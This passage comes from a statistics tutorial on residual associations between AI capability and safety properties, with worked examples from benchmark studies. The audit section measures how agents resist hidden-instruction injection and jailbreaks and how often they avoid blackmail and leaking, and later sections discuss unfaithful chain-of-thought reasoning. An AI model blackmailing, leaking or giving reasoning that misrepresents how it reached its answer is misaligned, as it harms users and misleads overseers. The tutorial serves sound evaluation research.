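with each cell weighted by the inverse of its gain's estimated variance. Their lemma justifies the change. They write the held-out score as true capability plus an error that is independent of the error in the gain. The shared term then disappears, and the expected slope is simply b times the reliability of the held-out score. The same reasoning holds after removing the constants, by the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem.

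They also ran the regression on simulated data in which capability had no effect. When they used the single agent's own success rate, the 95% interval lay entirely below zero in 19% to 20% of simulations. With held-out domains, this fell to 7%, compared with the 2.5% that a correct interval would give.

The main analysis had 12 cells, from four models in two families. The table compares its slope with the slopes from two other ways of measuring capability.

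| Where the capability score came from | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The other two domains (main analysis) | −0.41 | −1.51 to +0.68 |
| Separate runs in the same domain | −0.44 | −0.95 to +0.07 |
| The single-agent score used to calculate the gain | −0.55 | −1.16 to +0.06 |

The main slope means that the team's gain falls by 0.41 points for each extra point of capability, but the interval includes both a steep fall and a moderate rise, so the study doesn't show whether the gain depends on capability. The teams did worse overall, with a weighted mean gain of −28 points (95% interval −44 to −12). Part of that loss may come from a design flaw, since the planning agent never saw the exact specifications of the database tools and only a quarter of its orders to change data went through as written.

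Yang and Shi had expected to detect a slope as small as 0.20. Their calculation allowed only for sampling error between tasks, but the variance around the line was 18.6 times what sampling error would produce. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, succeeded in 34% of telecom tasks but averaged 78% in the other two domains. Such differences make the held-out score a poor measure of capability in the domain itself, so the slope is probably attenuated too.

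Because the true scatter is so large, the best weights would be nearly equal. The weighting made little difference here anyway, as an unweighted fit to the published cells gives a slope of −0.40 and a mean gain of −27. The cell with the largest weight is also the most extreme, with a loss of 80.7 points. Its weight is large because the single agent succeeded in 91% of the tasks and the team in 11%, and scores near the ends of the scale have small sampling variances.

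Yang and Shi's claim that a held-out score can hide a slope but never create one is true of shared error but not of confounding. Their constants adjust only for differences between families, so any difference other than capability between a family's stronger and weaker models can still affect the slope.

Replacing the family constants with model constants would bring back the original problem. A model's average over the other two domains is half the difference between its total over all three and its score in the current one. A model constant absorbs the total, leaving minus half the current score, so the regression would again use the single agent's own score, with the sign reversed. With two-way fixed effects, the capability score should come from separate questions or separate runs on the same task.

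### Subtracting the same reference from both scores

A shared term can cause problems even without sampling error. Kim and Moon studied whether models can predict which kinds of visual task they will do badly on. Before testing, they asked each model to predict its accuracy on each kind. Some kinds are hard for every model, so a prediction can be right without any self-knowledge. To allow for this, they needed to remove the other models' average accuracy on each kind of task, which served as a reference score.

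One way is to subtract the reference from both the prediction and the model's actual accuracy, then correlate the two differences. This would give a positive score even to a model that predicted the same percentage for every kind of task (+0.18 for Qwen3.5-9B and +0.34 for Gemma 4 31B). When the prediction is constant, the first difference varies only with the reference, which is also subtracted in the second. The two differences therefore rise and fall together unless the model's accuracy rises at least one point for each point of the reference.

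Kim and Moon instead used a partial correlation, which adjusts both the predictions and the accuracy for the reference. Each is adjusted with its own fitted line, so neither set of residuals has a linear trend with the reference, and a constant prediction scores zero. Subtracting model and task means in a two-way regression is safe for a similar reason, because capability and the property are each adjusted using only their own means.

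By this measure, the 26 open models with usable replies averaged +0.12 (95% interval −0.03 to +0.28). When Kim and Moon replaced each model's predictions with other models' predictions about themselves, the average was −0.01. The difference of 0.13 is only weak evidence of self-knowledge, since its interval barely includes zero.

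## Testing the residual association

Even when capability and the property are unrelated, the regression will usually return a nonzero slope by chance. The null hypothesis is that the true slope is zero, meaning that after we remove the model and task constants, cells with higher capability have neither higher nor lower property scores on average. Before looking at the results, a researcher should settle how to score the property, which capability measure to use and which cells to treat as related, because each choice can change the answer.

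The 95% interval for the slope is b ± t × SE, where

SE = √[(Σ residual² / degrees of freedom) / Σ(capability remainder)²]

and t comes from a table of the t distribution. The invented table of M1 to M3 fits the regression perfectly, so its standard error is zero. Changing six of the property scores by one point makes it more realistic:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 54 / 53 | 38 / 52 | 28 / 45 |
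| M2 | 68 / 65 | 64 / 58 | 48 / 57 |
| M3 | 88 / 77 | 78 / 70 | 74 / 63 |

The averages are the same as before and the slope is still −0.5, but six cells now differ from their fitted values by one point, so the squared residuals add up to 6.

### Degrees of freedom

With I models and J tasks, a complete table has I × J cells. The constants use I + J − 1 degrees of freedom and the slope uses one more, which leaves (I − 1)(J − 1) − 1. For three models and three tasks, that is 3.

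Regression software run on precomputed residuals does not count the model and task constants that were already estimated. It subtracts only the slope and an intercept from the nine cells, so it uses 7 degrees of freedom.

| | Constants in the regression | Ready-made remainders |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | 3 | 7 |
| Standard error | 0.167 | 0.109 |
| 95% interval | −1.03 to +0.03 | −0.76 to −0.24 |
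| p-value | 0.058 | 0.003 |

The second column understates the standard error by about a third, which makes an inconclusive result look very strong. To correct this, we multiply the standard error by √(7/3) and use the t value for 3 degrees of freedom, 3.18, instead of the value for 7, 2.36. With ten models and ten tasks, the correct degrees of freedom are 80 instead of 98, so the uncorrected standard error is only 10% too small.

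### Clusters

Even the correct count assumes that each cell's error is independent of the others. This is doubtful when one model supplies a whole row, even with a constant for each model. If a developer's safety training works better on coding than on law, the model's errors on several coding tasks will still be related. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) give the example of a teacher who helps some pupils more than others, so a constant for the classroom can't absorb the teacher's whole influence.

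A clustered standard error allows any pattern of related errors inside a cluster and assumes independence between clusters. For each cluster, we multiply every cell's residual by its capability remainder and add up the products. Then

SE² = Σ(cluster total)² / [Σ(capability remainder)²]²

If the products in a cluster tend to have the same sign, their total is large and the standard error grows. When each cluster has n cells whose products correlate at ρ, the true variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times the variance we would calculate assuming independence. With ten cells per model and a correlation of only 0.1, the true variance is 1.9 times as large, so the true standard error is 38% larger.

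In Choi and colleagues' table of ten models and ten languages, the correlation between general knowledge and cultural sensitivity was +0.23 after removing both sets of means. With 80 degrees of freedom, that gives t = 2.1 and p = 0.04. But a test clustered by model should use one fewer degree of freedom than the number of clusters, here 9, which raises the 5% threshold for t to 2.26. The result would miss that threshold even if clustering left the standard error unchanged, and with the factor of 1.9, t would fall to 1.5.

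We can cluster standard errors by model, by task or by developer. Clustering by task allows for faults in a task that affect several models at once, such as a grader that favours a certain style of answer. To allow for both models and tasks, we add the variance clustered by model to the variance clustered by task, then subtract the variance calculated from single cells, which would otherwise be counted twice. In small tables the result can be negative, and a cautious fix is to leave out the subtraction.

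When several models share one company's training recipe, it is natural to cluster by developer. Clustering by model treats those models as independent, which tends to produce false positives. Clustering by developer avoids this problem but leaves few clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues discuss two rules of thumb, which are to use the broadest clusters available or to use whichever level gives the largest standard error. The second rule is safer with few developers, because a standard error from a handful of clusters is often much too small.

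In the invented table, clustering by model gives a standard error of exactly zero, since the products of residual and capability remainder happen to sum to zero in each row. This estimate is unreliable because three row totals are too few to estimate a variance, and the totals use residuals from a line that we have already fitted to the same data.

The number of clusters the method needs depends on how similar the clusters are. MacKinnon and colleagues report that 20 can be enough when they are similar, while 200 can be too few when they are not. In an extreme simulation they cite, where one cluster held half the data, tests at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis almost half the time. A panel in which one company supplies most of the models has the same weakness.

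### Bootstraps over whole clusters

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating the analysis on artificial datasets made from the real one. We draw whole developers with replacement, keep all their models and refit the regression each time, because drawing single cells would break up the clusters. If only a few developers have many models, the results are erratic, since each of those developers will appear several times in some draws and not at all in others.

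MacKinnon and colleagues recommend a different method, the wild cluster bootstrap, for almost every clustered regression:

1. Fit the regression with the slope forced to zero, and save the fitted values and residuals.
2. For each cluster, toss a coin and either keep all its residuals or reverse all their signs.
3. Add these residuals to the fitted values to make new property scores.
4. Fit the full regression to the new scores and calculate t with a clustered standard error.
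5. Repeat about 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which t is further from zero than in the real data.

Every artificial dataset keeps the real capability scores and cluster sizes, which is one reason the method tends to be more accurate than resampling whole clusters. But five clusters allow only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs. Reversing every sign doesn't change the size of t, so only 16 results are distinct and the p-value can't usefully go below about 0.06. Replacing the coin with a six-valued random number gives 6⁵ = 7,776 patterns and a less coarse p-value, but the data still come from only five developers.

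When both models and tasks are samples from larger groups, we can resample rows and columns separately and keep the cells where they cross. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) derives how well this estimates the variance of a simple average. Suppose models, tasks and individual cells each contribute a variance of 1 to the scores in a ten-by-ten table. The true variance of the overall average is then 0.21. Resampling single cells gives an estimate of about 0.03, while resampling rows and columns gives about 0.27.

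*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites a proof that no bootstrap is exact for such tables, so a slightly wide interval is a reasonable compromise. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) extends the method from averages to a broad class of estimators in large tables. For a residual association, however, the interval may be much too wide, because Owen's formula triples the variance from cell-to-cell noise, which is most of what remains after we remove the constants.

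### Permutation tests

A permutation test shuffles the data in a way that should make no difference if the null hypothesis is true, and counts how often the shuffled slope is at least as large as the observed slope. We can shuffle whole rows, giving each model's property scores to another model while keeping every score under its own task, because shuffling individual cells would again treat them as independent.

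Three models allow six arrangements. In the table above, one arrangement has a slope of −0.5, one has +0.5 and four have 0. Two of the six slopes are at least as far from zero as the real one, so p = 0.33. The real arrangement is always one of the six, so p can't be less than 1/6, and no slope could be significant at the 5% level with three models. Five models allow 120 arrangements, which is enough for p to fall below 0.05.

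Shuffling rows assumes that any model was equally likely to have any other model's pattern of property scores. Models from the same developer probably resemble each other, so swapping rows between developers probably violates this assumption. Swapping only within developers avoids the problem but requires several models from each. Capability is also not randomly assigned to models, and MacKinnon and colleagues warn that permutation tests are not automatically exact, because their guarantee of exactness comes from random assignment.

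### Leaving out one developer at a time

We drop each developer's models in turn, refit the whole regression, including the task constants, and report the smallest and largest slopes. If the result depends on one developer's models, the slope will change sharply when we drop them.

The same slopes give a standard error, called the jackknife:

SE² = (G − 1)/G × Σ(slope without cluster g − full slope)²

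where G is the number of clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues found it more reliable than the usual clustered formula, sometimes by a wide margin. It isn't foolproof, since it also gives zero for the table above, where dropping any one model leaves the slope at −0.5.

They also describe a placebo test, which replaces capability with random numbers that have a similar pattern within developers, runs the association test many times, and counts the significant results. If far more than 5% are significant, the standard errors are too small.

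### When each data point is a pair of models

Some studies compare pairs of models, for instance to find out which ones make the same mistakes, which matters when one model checks another's work. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models, which form 703 pairs. They measured how different two models are by how poorly their answers to the same open-ended prompts compress together, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. They then measured how much more often than chance the two models gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks.

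Each model appears in 37 pairs, so one unusual model affects 37 data points. If a pair's value is the sum of a contribution from each model, with variance σ²(model), and a part specific to the pair, with variance σ²(pair), the average over all pairs of M models has variance

4σ²(model)/M + σ²(pair)/(number of pairs)

With 38 models and both variances equal to 1, this is about 0.107. Treating the pairs as independent would give 3/703, about 0.004, and a standard error too small by a factor of five. Adding pairs without adding models barely reduces the standard error.

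Tieman and Markou therefore resampled models. In each of 2,000 rounds, they drew 38 models with replacement, formed all the pairs except those that matched a model with itself, and recalculated the correlation with all the controls included. Leaving out one model at a time gave intervals of nearly the same width. In 300 simulations with no true association, the bootstrap interval excluded zero 3% of the time, so the method was slightly conservative.

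Models that differed more shared fewer wrong answers. The rank correlation averaged −0.22 over the ten benchmarks, after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how much their answers differed in meaning. The 95% interval of −0.31 to −0.12 reflects only the variation between benchmarks. All ten use the same 38 models, so the interval is probably too narrow to apply to other models. Resampling the models within each benchmark gave intervals that excluded zero for four of the ten.

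They also removed each model's average level from both measures, the equivalent of model constants for pairs. The association strengthened to −0.26, so it doesn't come only from some models being unusual in general. The form of the capability control mattered more. Without the adjustment for meaning, the correlation was −0.15 when they controlled for ranked accuracy. It was −0.08, with an interval that included zero, when they controlled linearly for raw accuracy.

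### The agent-safety audit of July 2026

*Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit by Wang and colleagues, applies many of these checks to whole models. They wanted to know whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could substitute one safety benchmark for another. They ran up to 22 models from nine developers on several benchmarks, three of which had broad coverage. R-Judge tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work, InjecAgent tests whether it resists hidden instructions, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

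In the audit, Wang and colleagues adjusted for one measured variable, the average of standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They did not use model fixed effects, because each model contributes only one point to each correlation. Other differences between models, such as safety training and skill with tools, remain uncontrolled.

They calculated partial rank correlations between the safety score and the outcome, adjusting both for capability. To get a p-value, they shuffled the outcome residuals among the models 99,999 times. The table gives the adjusted correlations with three outcomes that came from separate tests.

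| Safety score | Success at retail tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaking | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge (harmless records recognised) | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only the last figure is significant (p = 0.0005, 19 models), and no other p-value is below 0.11. The shuffling treats the 19 models as interchangeable, although they come from eight developers. Resampling whole developers gives a 95% interval of +0.17 to +0.97, which excludes zero but leaves the strength of the association very uncertain.

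AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation of +0.72 mainly shows that two tests of similar behaviour agree. The evidence is weaker still because two models had no usable AgentHarm score. When Wang and colleagues tried every combination of possible values for the missing scores, the correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78. However, if both models had scored 0.90 for safety, the developer interval would include zero, running from −0.22 to +0.90.

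The audit also shows that correlations from small panels are unstable. The trade-off that vanished as the panel grew from seven models to 18 was between R-Judge and AgentHarm. The seven-model correlation of −0.64 was not significant, because a rank correlation over seven points must be at least about 0.79 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level. The 18-model correlation of +0.02 is also unstable, since leaving out one developer at a time moved it between −0.22 and +0.39.

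The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaking also weakened in a larger panel, from −0.44 with 21 models (interval −0.85 to +0.09) to −0.16 with 40 (−0.54 to +0.22). It was not clearly different from zero in either panel. Before collecting the last models, Wang and colleagues predicted a correlation between −0.20 and +0.25, with an interval that would exclude the original −0.44. The estimate fell in the predicted range, but the interval still included −0.44. Within single developers' model lines, capability correlated positively with resisting jailbreaks (+0.26 on average) and negatively with avoiding blackmail and leaking (−0.14). Among Qwen's five models, these correlations were +0.80 and −0.90.

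One contrast was better supported. Over the same 20 models, capability correlated at +0.60 with success at retail tasks and at −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaking. The difference was −1.00, with an interval of −1.49 to −0.59 from resampling developers. In this panel, capability's relationship to the two outcomes clearly differed, even though the second correlation was not clearly different from zero. Testing the difference directly is better than noting that one correlation is significant and the other isn't.

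### The choice of metric

As with calibration in *Safetywashing*, how closely R-Judge tracks capability depends on the metric. R-Judge contains 571 records, of which 52.7% are unsafe. Wang and colleagues scored the models' verdicts with four metrics:

| Metric | What it rewards | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Recognising harmless records | +0.16 |
| Recall | Recognising unsafe records | +0.40 |
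| Balanced accuracy | The average of the two | +0.71 |
| F1 (the official metric) | Recognising unsafe records without too many false alarms | +0.76 |

A researcher would conclude that R-Judge mostly tracks knowledge if they used balanced accuracy, but would find almost no link if they used specificity. Neither conclusion is wrong, because the two metrics measure different things. A model that labels nearly every record harmless gets high specificity without any skill, whereas balanced accuracy requires it to tell harmless records from harmful ones, which more knowledgeable models seem to do better. The contrast held when each developer's models were left out in turn, with the correlation staying between +0.66 and +0.82 for balanced accuracy and between +0.04 and +0.32 for specificity.

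The official metric, F1, is also flawed because a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models, even though all five can tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. Calculating the score of a constant answer is useful before correlating any metric with capability.

The choice of metric can also reverse the sign of a correlation. Across the same 18 models, the adjusted correlation between R-Judge and avoiding blackmail and leaking was +0.41 when R-Judge was scored by specificity and −0.46 when it was scored by recall. Neither correlation was significant, so reporting only one would suggest a direction that the data don't support.

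AgentHarm has a different problem, since it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, among the weakest of the 18 models on GPQA, had the highest AgentHarm safety score. Weak models may score well because they are incompetent, which would lower the correlation between safety and capability. Wang and colleagues checked the main result by replacing the AgentHarm safety score with the refusal rate, and it fell from +0.72 to +0.67.

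### Planning for power

Power is the chance that a test detects an association of a given size. For a correlation across n independent models, the smallest one that we can detect with 80% power is about

r = tanh(2.8 / √(n − 3))

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the number of standard errors needed for significance, and 0.84, the additional standard errors needed to reach significance 80% of the time.

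| Models | Smallest detectable correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 18 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.28 |

The second row matches the 0.62 that Wang and colleagues report. For a true correlation of 0.4, they estimate their power at about 35%, so they would miss it about two times in three. Small panels also inflate the correlations that reach significance. With 18 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so if the true value is 0.4, every significant positive estimate is too high.

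For the two-way regression, the standard error of the slope is roughly

(SD of the errors) / [(SD of the capability remainders) × √((I − 1)(J − 1))]

With ten models, ten tasks, errors of 5 points and capability remainders of 3 points, the standard error of the slope is 5/(3 × 9) = 0.19, and the smallest detectable slope is 2.8 times as large, about 0.5. Halving the smallest detectable slope takes 19 models and 19 tasks, or ten of each with capability remainders twice as large. Choosing tasks on which models have different strengths therefore often takes less effort than testing more models. If errors cluster by model or developer, extra tasks help less than the formula implies. Noise in the capability scores flattens the slope, which reduces power further.

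The error figure should come from a pilot study, because Yang and Shi found that a figure based on sampling error alone can be far too low. With few clusters, it is safer to simulate the whole study. We generate a thousand datasets with the expected slope and clusters, run the planned test on each and count the significant results. Repeating this with a slope of zero shows whether the test produces too many false positives.

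### Correcting for many tests

Nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive. Holm's method, which Tieman and Markou use, keeps that chance at 5% or less. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that number, and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05.

Applying the method to the audit's nine adjusted correlations raises the smallest p-value from 0.0005 to 0.005 and the next from 0.11 to 0.91, so only the link between AgentHarm and jailbreaks remains significant. But these p-values come from shuffling individual models, which treats models from the same developer as independent. Resampling developers gave a tail probability of 0.018 for the same link, or 0.16 when multiplied by nine. Wang and colleagues caution that the 0.018 isn't a true p-value, so the 0.16 is only a rough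 indication that the result depends on assuming independence.

The correction for multiple testing has to count every test the researcher would have reported if it had been significant, including tests with alternative metrics. Testing four ways of scoring R-Judge against three outcomes already makes twelve tests. Wang and colleagues don't claim that their result survives correction for the whole set, because they planned later tests after seeing earlier results. No formula can count the tests they would have run if the earlier results had been different.

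## What a residual association, or its absence, establishes

A significant slope shows that two scores move together after we remove the model and task constants. We must still ask why they do, and what to conclude when the slope is near zero. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) faced both questions in *The Reliance Hypothesis* when they studied whether the reasoning a model writes out drives its answer.

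The idea behind their study goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). (A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) On seven of eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 175 billion parameters less often than those of one with 13 billion. Lanham and colleagues suggested that a model relies less on its reasoning when it can already predict the answer. Their figures for the larger model fit this, since cutting its reasoning short tended to change its answers less on tasks where it was more accurate without reasoning (a correlation of −0.94 over the eight tasks).

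Resck and colleagues applied the idea to languages. Models learn less in languages with little training text, so they should rely more on their reasoning in those languages, at least when a question requires recall.

### Reasoning in eight languages

They gave four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters the same 1,347 exam questions in eight languages. Four of the eight subjects mainly require knowledge, such as world religions, and four mainly require reasoning, such as abstract algebra. After a model had answered, they altered its reasoning, for example by having another model replace one word with its opposite. They then measured the fall in the logarithm of the probability that the first model gave to its original answer. A large fall means that the answer depended on the reasoning. The regression was

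reliance = model constant + subject constant + b × log₁₀(amount of text in the language) + error

The predictor is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) for each language in a large collection of web text, from about 43,000 for Yoruba to 2.8 trillion for English. It is a stand-in for what the models know, not a capability score. It seems reasonable, since the models' accuracy correlates with it at 0.91 across the eight languages. The regression has no language constants because they would absorb the predictor.

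| Change to the reasoning | Slope, knowledge subjects | Slope, reasoning subjects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first third | −0.08 | +0.24 | −0.31 |
| Replace every character with a dot | −0.15 | +0.08 | −0.23 |
| Insert a one-word mistake | −0.16 | +0.01 | −0.17 |
| Paraphrase the first three quarters | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.19 |

The slope of −0.16 means that each tenfold increase in text is associated with a 0.16 smaller fall in log-probability. English has nearly eight orders of magnitude more text than Yoruba, so the regression predicts a fall about 1.3 larger in Yoruba. The actual difference was 1.2. On reasoning subjects, the same mistake mattered about equally in all languages. Resck and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other measures of reliance, giving twelve combinations of measure and change. The gap between knowledge and reasoning subjects was negative in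 eleven of them and significant in seven.

Four models, eight subjects and eight languages yield at most 256 cells, but the predictor differs only between languages, so the evidence for the slope comes from eight data points. Resck and colleagues therefore used a permutation test, refitting the regression for each of the 40,320 (8!) possible ways to assign the eight text counts to the languages.

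This test also gives some protection against a result that depends on one language. Yoruba alone supplies 59% of the squared variation in the predictor. Suppose reliance were high in Yoruba and identical in the other seven languages. One in eight assignments would give Yoruba its own text count and so reproduce the real slope. The p-value would therefore be 0.125, which is not significant.

### Confidence as a mediator

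Resck and colleagues proposed that a model with less knowledge is less confident, and that low confidence makes it rely on its reasoning, which would make confidence a mediator. To test this, they fitted the regression with and without confidence and calculated how much of the slope disappeared when they included it.

In the test with an inserted mistake, controlling for the probability of the final answer removed 87% of the slope on knowledge subjects, and controlling for its logarithm removed 70%. Controlling for confidence over the whole chain of thought removed at most 5%. These percentages are imprecise because there are only eight languages, and confidence and the amount of text rise together across them, so the regression can barely separate their effects. In the paraphrasing test, controlling for final-answer probability removed 141% of the slope, which means the slope changed sign.

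Confidence didn't explain why reliance fell as the amount of text increased in knowledge subjects but not in reasoning subjects, because confidence rose at almost the same rate in both. A shared change in confidence could produce this difference only if confidence affected reliance more for one kind of question than for the other.

The proposed mechanism also doesn't fit individual answers well. On knowledge subjects, the eight languages' average confidence and average reliance on reasoning correlated at −0.97, so models relied more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident. Within a language, the correlation was −0.01, so a model relied on its reasoning no more for its less confident answers than for its others. Resck and colleagues call this a Simpson's paradox, although the association mostly vanishes within languages instead of reversing.

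Any cause that affects a whole language would produce this pattern, and limited knowledge of the language is one candidate. The confidence measure may also be part of the explanation, because it is taken after the model has written its reasoning. A model that started with no basis for an answer but settled on one while reasoning would count as confident. Measuring confidence before the reasoning might show a link within languages that this measure misses.

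### What a non-zero slope leaves open

A non-zero residual slope rules out explanations that rely only on lasting differences between models or between tasks, as long as each difference adds the same amount to every cell for that model or task. It can also help with prediction. If a model tends to be less honest on tasks where it is unusually capable, testers should examine those tasks first, whatever the cause.

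A residual association could still come from causes that vary from cell to cell. In the first, noise-free version of the invented table of M1 to M3, the slope is −0.5. Suppose capability has no effect on the property, but each developer gave its model extra training on one task: M1 on Task 1, M2 on Task 2 and M3 on Task 3. In that cell, the training adds 6 points of capability and removes 3 points of the property, perhaps because it rewards confident answers. Applying these changes to scores that contain only model and task differences gives exactly the nine cells of the table. No test on those cells could distinguish targeted training from an effect of capability.

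Contamination and the fit between a prompt and a model can have a similar effect. A model trained on the questions for one task will score higher on that task and may also behave differently there. If a model misreads the answer format on one task, both its accuracy and its honesty score may fall.

In the study of eight languages, the most worrying variable of this kind is the share of usable answers. The models produced reasoning and an answer in the required form for 97% of questions in English but only 35% in Yoruba. One model, Aya, did so for 4% of the Yoruba questions, or about 50 answers. The usable answers may not be typical. The inserted mistakes were also less clean in some languages, because the model making the edits sometimes rewrote or cut the reasoning instead of changing one word.

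Comparing knowledge subjects with reasoning subjects removes many such problems, because anything about a language that affects both equally cancels out. Influences that affect knowledge questions more still remain. The questions are translated from an American benchmark, and 28% of the originals require culturally sensitive knowledge. Cultural distance, and not only the amount of text, could therefore make the knowledge questions harder in Yoruba.

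Resck and colleagues refitted the regression on several subsets of the data from the inserted-mistake test:

| Data used | Slope, knowledge subjects | Gap | Gap significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All usable answers | −0.16 | −0.17 | Yes |
| Correct answers only | −0.08 | −0.10 | Yes |
| Edits that changed a single word | −0.10 | −0.08 | No |
| Cells with at least 30 answers | −0.08 | −0.04 | No |
| Without Aya and Llama | −0.06 | −0.06 | No |

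The gap kept the same sign in every subset but shrank by at least two fifths. The lower power of smaller subsets could explain the loss of significance but not the smaller estimates. Sparse cells and faulty edits probably account for part of the original gap. The version of the test that replaces the reasoning with dots uses no editing model, and its gap was significant in 19 of 21 checks.

Reverse causation is unlikely here, since a model's reliance on its reasoning can't change how much Yoruba there is on the web. It is a bigger concern when the predictor is a capability score. An honest model may decline to answer questions it is unsure about, which lowers its score if the benchmark counts unanswered questions as wrong. The regression can't show which way the causation runs, because swapping capability and the property gives the same t value.

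#### Overlap between the two measures

A slope can also appear because the two scores partly measure the same thing. Lanham and colleagues introduced a common measure of unfaithful reasoning, which is how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. The argument is that reasoning which never changes the answer probably didn't produce it. But a model that is right 90% of the time with or without it must give the same answer on at least 80% of questions, so high accuracy forces the unfaithfulness score up.

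Weak models can also score high on unfaithfulness because some choose the same letter whatever the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) corrected for this by dividing the score by how often a model repeats its letter after the answer options are reordered. Accuracy then explained 74% of the variance in unfaithfulness, up from 2.5%. They took this as a reason to doubt the measure.

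Part of that link comes from the correction itself. When the options are reordered, an accurate model picks the right option under its new letter, so it rarely repeats a letter and its score is divided by a small number. With four options, a model that is always right would score about 4 and one that always answers "A" would score 1, even though neither ever changes its answer after reasoning.

Human judgements of faithfulness are related to accuracy in the opposite direction from measures based on unchanged answers. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) found that 69% of the reasoning that annotators had marked as unfaithful led to wrong answers. Checking whether the answer was wrong detected unfaithful reasoning at least as well as any purpose-built metric the paper tested, though a language model judge did better. A researcher would probably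 find that unfaithfulness rises with capability if they measured it by unchanged answers, and that it falls if they used human labels.

Resck and colleagues reduced this problem in one check by analyzing only correct answers. The slope on knowledge subjects halved and was no longer significant, so overlap with accuracy may explain some of the original slope.

#### Slopes that differ between models

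A single slope may not describe any of the models well. Resck and colleagues used rank correlations between reliance and the amount of text to calculate the gap between knowledge and reasoning subjects for each model. The gap was −0.56 for Aya, −0.37 for Llama, −0.21 for Gemma and −0.09 for Qwen. All four had the same sign, but someone deploying Qwen should expect little difference between the two kinds of subject. Aya, which had the largest gap, also had the fewest usable answers in Swahili and Yoruba.

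### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

We can't rule out a confounder that nobody measured, but we can calculate how strong it would have to be to produce the slope. When a regression leaves out a confounder, the bias in the slope is

bias = (effect of the confounder on the property) × (change in the confounder per point of capability)

In the targeted-training example, training lowers the property by 3 points. After we remove the constants, capability is 6 points higher in the trained cells than in the others, so each additional point of capability corresponds to an increase of 1/6 in the training indicator (1 for trained cells, 0 for the others). The bias is therefore −3 × 1/6 = −0.5, which accounts for the entire slope.

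For an unmeasured confounder we know neither factor. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, therefore rewrote the formula in terms of shares of variance, which are easier to judge. Their robustness value assumes that the confounder explains the same share of the remaining variation in the predictor as in the outcome, and gives the share that would reduce the slope to zero. It requires only the t value and the degrees of freedom from an ordinary regression:

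f² = t² / degrees of freedom

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Their main example is a survey of 1,276 refugees from Darfur. In a regression with a constant for each village, people whom attackers had injured were more favourable to peace than others (t = 4.18, 783 degrees of freedom). This gives an f² of 0.022 and a robustness value of 13.9%. A confounder that explained 7.6% of the residual variance in both injury and attitudes to peace would be enough to make the result non-significant.

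We can judge whether such a confounder is plausible by comparing it with a variable we did measure. Gender was the most obvious influence on whom the attackers targeted. A confounder as strong as gender would explain at most 0.9% of the remaining variation in injury and 12.5% of that in attitudes, which is not enough to remove the association. A confounder three times as strong would still leave a third of the association. The documentation for *sensemakr*, the software that performs these calculations, stresses that they do not show whether such a confounder exists.

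Applying the formula to Choi and colleagues' residual correlation of +0.23 between general knowledge and cultural sensitivity (t = 2.1) gives an f² of 0.056 and a robustness value of 21%. A confounder would therefore have to explain about a fifth of the remaining variation in both scores to account for the whole correlation. The amount of text in each language that a developer included in training probably affects both scores and could easily explain that much. A confounder that explained only about 1% of the remaining variation in each score would make the correlation statistically insignificant. These figures also assume that the 100 cells are independent.

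#### Confounders that vary only between groups

The calculation changes when the predictor has one value per group, such as the amount of text in each language. A confounder of that slope can only work through differences between languages, so it can't explain the variation in reliance within a language. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (Strezhnev, 2026) shows that the usual formula doesn't account for this limit and makes results look more fragile than they are. The paper's correction divides f² by the share of the remaining outcome variation that lies between groups. In a study of rising sea levels and attitudes to climate policy across American counties, that share was 32%, and the correction raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%.

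With eight languages, even a larger robustness value wouldn't be very reassuring. The share of usable answers correlates at 0.99 with the logarithm of the amount of text. Even if the language averages for reliance correlated at −0.9 with the amount of text, a confounder that tracked the amount of text as closely as the share of usable answers does would need to explain only about 10% of the remaining variation in those averages to reduce the slope to zero. Comparing knowledge and reasoning subjects protects much better against confounding, because a confounder of the gap between them must affect the two kinds of subject differently.

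Mediator tests have the same weakness, since an unmeasured variable may affect both the mediator and the outcome. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) derives a robustness value for that case.

### What a slope near zero can mean

A non-significant slope often results from too little information. Once we remove the constants, hardly any variation in capability may remain, as Blandfort and Pawar found for exam subjects. Noise in the remaining variation flattens the slope, and a small table has low power to detect a slope. The earlier example study, with ten models and ten tasks, would probably miss a slope of 0.3 even if the capability scores contained no error.

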